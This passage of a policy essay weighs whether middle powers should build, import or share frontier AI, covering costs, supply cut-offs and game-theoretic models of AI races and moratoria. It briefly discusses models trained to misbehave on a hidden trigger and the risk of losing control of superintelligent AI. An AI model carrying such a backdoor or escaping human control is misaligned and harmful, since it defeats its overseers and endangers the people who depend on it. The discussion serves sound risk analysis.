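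Japan may come closer. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese initiative with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, nearly three times as many as South Korea has budgeted for. Under the assumptions used above for the Korean cluster, Noetra could put 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year into final training runs, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. However, Noetra is building models for robots and factories, and the leading developers will have advanced further by the time its chips have run for a year. Still, a rich country can evidently buy enough chips to train a model only a year or two behind the frontier, though it also needs people who can use them.

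*Against Comparative Advantage* warns that experts have dismissed such attempts before. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea, which had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand for steel, should shift its efforts to machinery. The American Export-Import Bank then refused to lend to the Korean steelmaker POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer.

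But POSCO had twelve years, and Japanese steelmakers sold it their technology and helped plan its plant. Frontier developers don't sell their training methods, and a model that matched today's best in 2038 would be worth very little. Other countries have tried the same thing with steel and failed. Nigeria began building the Ajaokuta steelworks in 1979, and forty years later its blast furnace still hadn't made any steel.

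### Premise 2: a failed attempt yields little

A state can get most of the lasting benefits of a failed frontier attempt without making one. It can buy a cluster to run other developers' models, and its engineers can learn by adapting open-weight models or training smaller ones, as they have in Singapore and Switzerland. They would not, however, gain experience with very large training runs.

Leicht thinks a half-successful attempt can do harm, which would make *R* negative. A government that ignores AI can change course when it notices it has fallen behind, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will keep hearing that things are going well and will put off admitting failure to avoid embarrassment. It may also protect the developer by regulating foreign competitors or steering public contracts to it, which leaves the whole economy with weaker tools. Leicht says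 French civil servants already start meetings by struggling with a domestic substitute for Zoom before giving up and using the telephone.

He also doubts that following the frontier will stay affordable. Suppose a follower has to spend 5 per cent of what a leader spends on development compute. At Anthropic's current rate, that is $650 million a year. If Anthropic's spending quadruples again over the next year, the follower's annual cost rises to $2.6 billion, more than twice Mistral's annual revenue target. The 5 per cent is illustrative, but at any fixed percentage a follower will struggle to cover the cost unless its revenue grows as fast as the leader's spending.

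The premise therefore holds up well as long as the state can buy or download something better than its own model.

### Premise 3: foreign models will stay available on tolerable terms

Suppliers can restrict access without a complete cut-off like that of June 2026. They can approve customers one by one, cap usage, slow down answers or release models later abroad. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government on a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. This suggests that Washington can treat access as a favour to grant or refuse.

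Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that in late May a handful of American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and suggests that future models could come with similar delays. Most foreign businesses could tolerate such a delay. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on average, so an American model that arrived two months late would still be more capable than the free alternatives. The delay would matter more in cyber defence, because an attacker with early access could do a lot of damage in two months.

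The supply of open-weight models is not secure either. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, Alibaba did not release the weights of its two latest Qwen models, and Meta withheld those of Muse Spark, partly because the model had crossed an internal safety threshold. In July 2026 there were reports that the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the lobbying that followed. An association representing 179 founders and companies asked for continued access with safeguards, and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral argued that defenders need such models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. If the American government also limited which Chinese models its allies could use, it would control both a state's imports and the open-weight models meant to replace them.

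But American companies have good reason to keep selling abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking window for influencing how AI spreads. That gives Washington a motive to offer decent terms while it can. Most states can probably count on access to good models but not to the best ones, especially for security work.

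### Premise 4: the money does more good elsewhere

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state with limited resources almost certainly gets more protection today by spending a pound on securing critical infrastructure than by spending it on training a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries not already at the frontier. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. *Against Comparative Advantage*, whose writer worked at Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, reports that the taskforce decided a proposed "BritGPT" was a poor use of public money.

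The proposal assumes that a government would spend the savings on something better, but one that cancels a national laboratory may borrow less instead. The case for importing also depends on the size of the programme it would replace. Almost any state has better uses for the $7 billion to $15 billion a year that a frontier developer needs, but a model for a national language can cost a few million dollars, which many states could afford along with the alternatives.

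### What an importing state would buy

Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions and online access too unreliable for something a whole economy depends on, because young companies keep changing their prices, products and terms. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with several large developers. The agreements would supply the government directly and guarantee terms on which the country's companies could buy. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are a partial version of this, but most are too small to serve an entire economy.

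Leicht distinguishes three risks and suggests a different protection against each:

| What the supplier does | Leicht's comparison | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raises prices or worsens the service | A predatory software company | Data centres and software that work with any developer's models |
| Cuts supply when computing power is scarce or to raise prices | OPEC, the oil cartel | Inference from several companies and countries, some of it at home |
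| Stops supplying altogether | Russia | High-security domestic data centres for essential work, and a second-rank developer in a friendly country |

A country cannot stockpile a model's answers for a crisis the way it can stockpile oil, so it needs spare computing capacity, which is expensive to keep idle.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy that would reduce the damage from a cut-off. Important organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would regularly practise switching to it. The state would store the weights itself, because a download site can close as suddenly as an online service. Governments would also negotiate published criteria for any restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a state can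 do at home:

| Element | What it involves | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to national languages and priorities | Under $10 million each |
| Testing and talent | Measuring what models can do, and training people to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
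| Control over data | Laws and institutions for auditing AI systems | Modest |

The proposal's estimate for domestic inference is plausible. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips, so one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would be enough. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, a rack that draws 140 kilowatts costs about $5.3 million, including its share of the building. A budget of $100 million would buy about 19 racks, or 1,350 chips. South Korea expects 2,000 similar chips to serve 10 million people a day, which suggests that 1,350 could serve nearly 7 million. K3 may need more computing per answer than the Korean models, and agents that work for hours need far more computing than a chatbot. So the money would probably cover a government's essential work but not the needs of a whole economy.

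Running AI models domestically protects a state against a cut-off only if the state controls the weights, since a foreign company that hosts a closed model there still has to obey its own government.

Britain is already following much of this plan and spending well above the indicative costs. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. It has a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. A group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly a matter for diplomacy, since it lost access in June like everyone else.

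### The case for a domestic fallback model

*Against Comparative Advantage* accepts that access to American models should remain the priority, but proposes that each middle power also have a national laboratory. The state and large domestic companies would back the laboratory, which would try to improve on the best open-weight models. Businesses and security agencies could build on its model and keep using it if the United States severely limited access to American ones. American developers would also have less power to raise prices if their customers had a better alternative.

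A state can already keep a copy of K3, but the essay argues that this isn't enough, because Chinese developers may stop publishing and American ones will hold back any open model that would compete with their closed products. It also argues that governments cannot trust Chinese models with security work, because a developer can train a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. This point is the most persuasive. A ministry might use K3 to translate forms but would hesitate to let it search defence software for flaws.

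The essay argues that middle powers need frontier AI because small differences in capability can be decisive in security and in some markets. But if that is true, a fallback that trails the frontier will often lose as well. If a larger gap is tolerable, a stored copy of a trusted open-weight model may be good enough. A national laboratory is therefore worth its cost only if its model is clearly better than any other the state can trust.

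Few laboratories are likely to manage that. Mistral has had more than three years and €5.8 billion, and Large 4 still trails several Chinese open-weight models in independent tests. A new laboratory would first have to catch up with Mistral. Leicht suggests that European allies could instead sustain Mistral as their joint fallback, provided they don't force anyone to use its products. Leicht also leaves open the possibility that national laboratories will eventually merge. Most middle powers would get better value from sharing the cost of one decent fallback than from owning a weak one.

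### Skills and bargaining power

A country that stops building models may lose the people who understand them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend incentives to keep AI specialists at home, since many move to where the computers are. Testing foreign models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, gives some of them a reason to stay. But testing a model doesn't teach anyone to train one on 100,000 chips, and a country that abstains for ten years will find it hard to start building frontier models.

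A country can also bargain with what it supplies. Europe, Japan and South Korea make machines, materials and memory that American AI companies cannot do without. In principle, they could withhold these if Washington withheld its models. *Against Comparative Advantage* objects that such a threat works only if the country can endure American retaliation. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists the retaliation middle powers might face if they built their own frontier laboratory: sweeping tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia's chips and restricted access to coding agents.

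The timing also favours the United States. Washington can stop access to a model within hours, while chipmakers could keep using their installed ASML machines for months or longer after the Netherlands stopped selling new ones. Withholding South Korean memory would have a faster effect, because every new AI chip needs some. Control over these supplies is therefore more useful against a long cut-off than a short one. American law also reaches some foreign equipment that contains American technology, and ASML develops the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

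Brookings advises against treating these supplies as weapons and recommends making the mutual dependence visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. Even that could cause friction if countries organised it together. In August Reuters reported that the United States had drafted a letter telling countries they could not belong to both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, and "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with Washington's expectations.

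### Caffarra's objection to integration

In a later essay, *Alliance Engine*, Leicht proposes that Europe gain leverage by combining its industry with American AI. European manufacturers would contribute data, factories and expertise, and American developers would contribute the models. American companies could also build data centres in Europe that they struggle to build at home. Each side would have a reason to keep to the agreement.

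In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026), an economist who works on competition cases, asks who will control the combined system of a factory and the American model it runs on, and who will keep the profits. She expects Europe's dependence on American cloud services to spread to its factories, and wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and AI systems instead.

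Economists call this a hold-up problem. A carmaker can choose between several developers before it signs a contract. Once it has rebuilt its production lines around one of them, switching would mean retraining staff and perhaps stopping work, while the developer would lose only one customer among thousands. The developer can then raise its price. Europe would have the most leverage before it integrated and less every year afterwards.

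Leicht's import plan partly addresses this problem, because it calls for software that lets users replace one model with another. But a model is harder to replace the more closely a company has fitted it to its machines. To remain able to switch, the carmaker would need to keep its production data and its own tests of whether a model works, and use them to adapt a competitor's model. Brookings suggests a similar safeguard, in which companies train shared models without letting the raw data leave the plant.

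Forethought, a research group, is less worried about the profits. It argues that most of the inputs that make AI economically useful are outside the United States, so most of the value AI adds should be created abroad. Much of that value would stay there if developers competed on price, but a dominant developer could charge enough to capture a large part of it. Forethought also recommends adopting frontier AI widely, because a cut-off would then hurt the developers more, though as Caffarra points out, it would also hurt the users more.

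A complete European alternative would have to include a frontier model, with all the costs already described. Caffarra's case for European-owned data centres is stronger. If Europeans own the machines that run their industrial AI, they can switch to another model, even a somewhat worse one, when a supplier misbehaves.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

The best option also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues sort the possibilities by two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. Each combination favours a different strategy:

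| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage to secure imports |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiated imports, perhaps a joint frontier laboratory |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Very rapid adoption of whatever is cheap |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Steady adoption and modest national models |

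In the Chokepoint World scenario, large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and the leading developers learn to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the most powerful models. Imports are then least reliable and alternatives hardest to build, so states with nothing to bargain with are in the worst position.

If the premium is large but progress is slow, the leaders are easier to catch. Entering the race makes most sense in this scenario, because a joint laboratory that needs five years to get going might still produce something useful. Negotiated access would cost less, but Chatham House warns that a country aligned with one superpower has few options if that superpower's priorities change.

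When everybody can get a model nearly as good as the best, building an expensive one is pointless, and countries compete on how well they use AI. Companies have little time to adapt if progress is fast, but slow progress lets governments find out what works before they spend much.

According to Winter-Levy, supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost all these futures, and most valuable in those most dangerous for middle powers. Fast progress increases demand for chips, memory and the machines that make them, so suppliers earn more whether the premium is large or small. If the premium is large, they can also bargain for access. If progress is slow and the premium is small, they have less need to bargain but still have a profitable industry. A national frontier laboratory is worthwhile in far fewer circumstances.

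This mostly helps countries that already have such an industry. Taiwan was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and few countries could build anything comparable before the end of this decade. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends choosing specific areas in which to develop leverage while staying open to trade. This leverage can also weaken, because the United States has an incentive to make more of these goods itself, as Leicht acknowledges.

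The frontier premium also varies by task, so a country can be in several of these scenarios at once. In late 2026, progress is fast. Open-weight models are good enough for much office work, which resembles Transform or Die, but they are far behind the best models at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is closer to Chokepoint World. A government could therefore use cheap models in most ministries and save its bargaining power for getting its security agencies access to the best ones.

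### A rich chip supplier

The premises for abstaining are weakest for rich states that supply the chip industry, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. South Korea can pay for a model of K3's class, and it could use the 10,000 chips for inference if the training went badly. But its memory exports give Washington a reason to keep it supplied, so although South Korea is the country best able to afford a fallback, it needs one less than most.

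Such a state should probably protect its place in the supply chain first, then secure imports and domestic inference. A second-rank model is a reasonable addition if partners share the cost. Competing with the American leaders without partners would be a poor use of the money, even for this state.

### A large middle-income state

Brazil could raise $7 billion a year for a frontier programme, but that is about a quarter of what it spends on Bolsa Família, its main cash benefit for poor households, and $15 billion would be half. This opportunity cost is a strong argument against a frontier programme. Lawfare reports that Brazil and India have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic computing power, with future commitments in the billions. That is enough for domestic inference and a respectable national model, since a programme on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would cost only tens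 of millions.

These countries' many potential users give them some weight in negotiations with developers. They should be more careful about offering cheap sites for data centres. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing power among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price. An interest rate three percentage points higher would add about $1.1 billion (13 per cent) to the $8.5 billion annual cost of a one-gigawatt site, which could cancel the benefit of cheap power.

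Governments may try to make up the difference with tax breaks. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) mentions a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. It warns that too many such deals leave the public with much of the risk while companies keep much of the return.

### A small poor state

Nepal is one of ten countries that CNAS added to its index of sovereign AI projects in 2026. Its national income is about $45 billion a year, and a frontier developer would cost between a sixth and a third of that. Even the $100 million inference centre described above would be a serious expense, so sharing one with neighbouring countries would make more sense.

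In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), Grigorian warns that many developing countries already have high public debt and often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. He thinks they can still benefit by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use AI. The World Bank agrees that developing countries don't need giant models of their own, but adds that they must also adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions, and often to basic phones and unreliable electricity.

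A small, poor state has little bargaining power if a developer loses interest in it. But its choice of suppliers is growing because China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer, according to Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026). It would also lose less from an American cut-off, because advising farmers or helping teachers rarely requires the best model.

The choice would matter more if AI progressed very rapidly. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes that AI-driven machines will eventually account for most economic growth, and argues that poor countries should do all they can to help their firms acquire them. He considers this more promising than buying shares in frontier companies, which Forethought recommends to richer states. A country's own language model would do little for a factory that cannot get credit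 or reliable electricity.

Many households lack even an affordable way to reach a chatbot. The Center for Global Development cites 2023 figures showing that 63 per cent of Africans owned a mobile phone but only 37 per cent used the internet. A chatbot could reach phone owners who don't use the internet by text message, but sending one text can cost as much as sending 58,775 messages of similar size over mobile data. A telecoms regulator that lowered the price of texts might help these households more than any model their government could train.

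## Whether another entrant makes the race more dangerous

A state that could afford a frontier developer might still have a reason not to start one. If more developers compete to build the most powerful AI, each may take less care, and a serious accident could harm people everywhere. Most of the support for this argument comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

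### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the standard model. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster.

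A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities, which are 3.0 and 2.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth about 0.6 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it would choose the lower safety level. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own level to 0.4. The second team would then need a level of 0.2 to tie, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided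 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A third team with a capability of 1.5 would change nothing. One with 2.9 would halve the lead and raise the risk to 80 per cent. One with 3.6 would be so far ahead that it could be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is small, cutting corners gains a team a lot, and if μ is large, skill usually decides the race. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

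| What each team knows | μ = 1: two, three, five teams | μ = 4: two, three, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0%, 33%, 60% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56%, 63%, 72% | 4.7%, 3.1%, 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42%, 53%, 67% | 12%, 17%, 27% |

Extra teams raise the risk in most cases. They make no difference if skill matters so much that every team already chooses complete safety. They can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams compromise on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. The benefit is small, and in this example part of it is lost once there are five teams.

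### Models of a moratorium

Two later papers examine whether states would agree to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys. If that happens, both states suffer a loss of *C*, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

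Their formulas give two thresholds for *C* when the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. If *C* is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A moratorium can therefore be in a state's own interest if its government is sufficiently afraid of losing control. Roussel and colleagues infer from opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes that this fear is growing, but these are weaker evidence than a government's willingness to give something up. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

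Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, governments know this, and governments care most about survival. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every other military, which would leave little time to learn to control it. Even if the AI were controlled, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

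Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained. In their illustration, restraint by both is worth 10 to each, and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too.

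Adding states makes mutual restraint harder. If one state racing is enough to defeat the others' restraint, and the states decide independently, each of three states must believe that each of the others has at least a 33 per cent chance of holding back. With five states, the figure is 58 per cent. One shared laboratory would therefore damage trust less than several national ones, and Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend encouraging teams to merge.

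### How close an entrant would have to be

None of these models describes a state like France or South Korea. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium, but haven't modelled this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, lists smaller states among its omissions. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, but they draw every team's capability from the same range. A newcomer in their model is therefore as likely to lead as any other team, whereas a real one would start far behind.

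Frontier developers publish test results and sell access to their models, so they know roughly where their rivals stand. The leader's safety then depends only on its lead over the runner-up, and an entrant in fifth place has no effect. If the teams are companies, the race is already about as close as it can be, and another European or Korean developer would hardly change that. Only a point separated the two best models on the Artificial Analysis index in October. If the teams are states, the lead that matters is America's over China, which has been about seven months. A shared laboratory would reduce that lead only if its models were less than seven months behind the American ones. Leicht's $500 billion project might achieve this for a while, but South Korea's programme aims only to match the best Chinese models.

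Luck gives competitors who are far behind more influence. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong's model so that the highest score no longer guarantees victory. In their formula, a state whose score is one point lower wins 27 per cent of the time if results are very uncertain and 0.7 per cent of the time if they are fairly predictable. They find that uncertainty usually makes the race safer overall, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances of winning. They also find that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, which supports the view that an obviously weak entrant would not worry the leaders much.

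The danger also depends on how hostile the entrant is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is more than moderately hostile to the leader and fairly close to it in capability. A laboratory run by American allies would probably not meet both conditions, although another cut-off like the one in June 2026 would bring it closer to meeting them.

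Roussel and colleagues' model seems to imply the opposite. With a moderate gap in capability, the weaker state gives up racing only if *C* is above about 3.6, even when the stronger state has paused. But this threshold shows only that the weaker state gains something by racing. With a very large gap, racing raises its chance of winning from 0.005 to 0.02 per cent. The model leaves out the cost of racing, and no government would pay billions of dollars a year for so small a gain.

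There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person game in which an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps instead of one but could lose them their winnings. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Further analysis showed that an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The effect of falling behind was weaker than the title implies, since it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The game had no third player, and an unsafe move put only that player's own winnings at risk.

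A distant entrant could still add danger in ways that these models don't include. It might publish the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, with safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's. Thieves would also have another laboratory to steal from, probably one with less security experience.

Another entrant could also shorten a pause by the leading countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A shared laboratory one year behind the frontier would halve that time unless its members joined the pause. This is the best safety argument against a well-funded attempt. It has become more relevant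 in practice since September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing down. Experts assessed those commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

### Concentration of power and safety research

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who expect the first owner of superintelligence to dominate everyone else from people who expect humanity to lose control of it. People who mainly fear loss of control see each additional capable developer as another chance of disaster, while those who fear domination may welcome a competitor. Others expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the world order, and they see another developer mostly as an economic matter.

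Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these fears for Western developers. Merging them into a single project would reduce racing among them, but it would also remove the competitors best able to expose the project's misconduct, and the rest of the world would probably get worse access to AI. Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because concentrating so much power could make a coup easier, but it is very unsure and calls the work a rough research note.

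The argument supports a foreign developer only if that developer is close to the frontier. A laboratory three years behind is harmless in the racing models, but it also could not stop an American company or government from using superintelligence to dominate others. A laboratory near the frontier would limit the leaders' power more, but it would also put more pressure on them to cut corners.

Competition can improve safety too. Forethought notes that developers may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or examine rivals' systems for faults. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to switch to the safe option if their opponent had just played safe. A public laboratory without shareholders could set such an example, but a government that had spent billions to catch up might be as impatient as any investor. Researchers can do much of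 this safety work on open-weight models, or by testing other developers' systems. They would need their own laboratory mainly to study how a frontier model changes during training.

Even a small effect on safety would matter more than the budget. Suppose a catastrophe would cost France 30 years of national income, or about $100 trillion. If a shared laboratory raised the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss to France alone would be $100 billion, as much as it costs to run a frontier developer for 7 to 14 years. An equal reduction in risk would be worth the same amount. The models do not show whether an increase or a reduction is more likely, so the safety argument is a reason for caution about a very large project. It has little force against a national programme that stays well behind the frontier.

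### What abstaining states can do about the race

Countries without frontier developers can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the European Union does with its AI Act. If a developer has to change how it trains a model to enter a large market, everyone else gets the safer model as well. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice effective on paper but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became burdensome, because a developer could ask the American government to retaliate. He also criticises safety advocates who hesitate to support European frontier models for fear of adding a competitor to the race.

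Having a domestic AI developer can weaken a government's support for binding AI rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for general-purpose models in the AI Act, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against them. A state without a developer can regulate with fewer conflicts of interest.

The chip supply chain offers a stronger means of control. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce a halt without every country joining. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be essential to the coalition, both to restrict supplies and to track new chips. Restricting lithography machines takes effect slowly, but that matters less here because the aim is to curb the growth of computing power over several years. These countries would, however, use up leverage they also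 need to secure imports. Leicht expects few governments to use it for a global cause, though he warns that desperate ones might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough.

A treaty could also restrict abstainers more than they expect. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to monitor those above 10²². Training Switzerland's Apertus took almost seven times the compute the ban would allow, so a country could stay well below the frontier and still have to give up training its own large model.

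The United States and China would lead this treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues expect it to admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which could come from a chip industry as well as a laboratory. Recent diplomacy also suggests that a state can be heard without a laboratory. Russia has no frontier developer, but its president met Trump and Xi at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the summit agreed nothing of significance. In September, world leaders at the United Nations had called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

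A credible ability to build a frontier model might still give a state bargaining power. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard promises not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A state that could never have built the technology has little to offer in such a trade. South Korea could ask for much more than Nepal, and could do so before paying the full cost of a frontier programme.

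The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much influence a state can have over a technology it does not have. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons programme, first proposed the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution on it in 1961. The treaty opened for signature only in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft.
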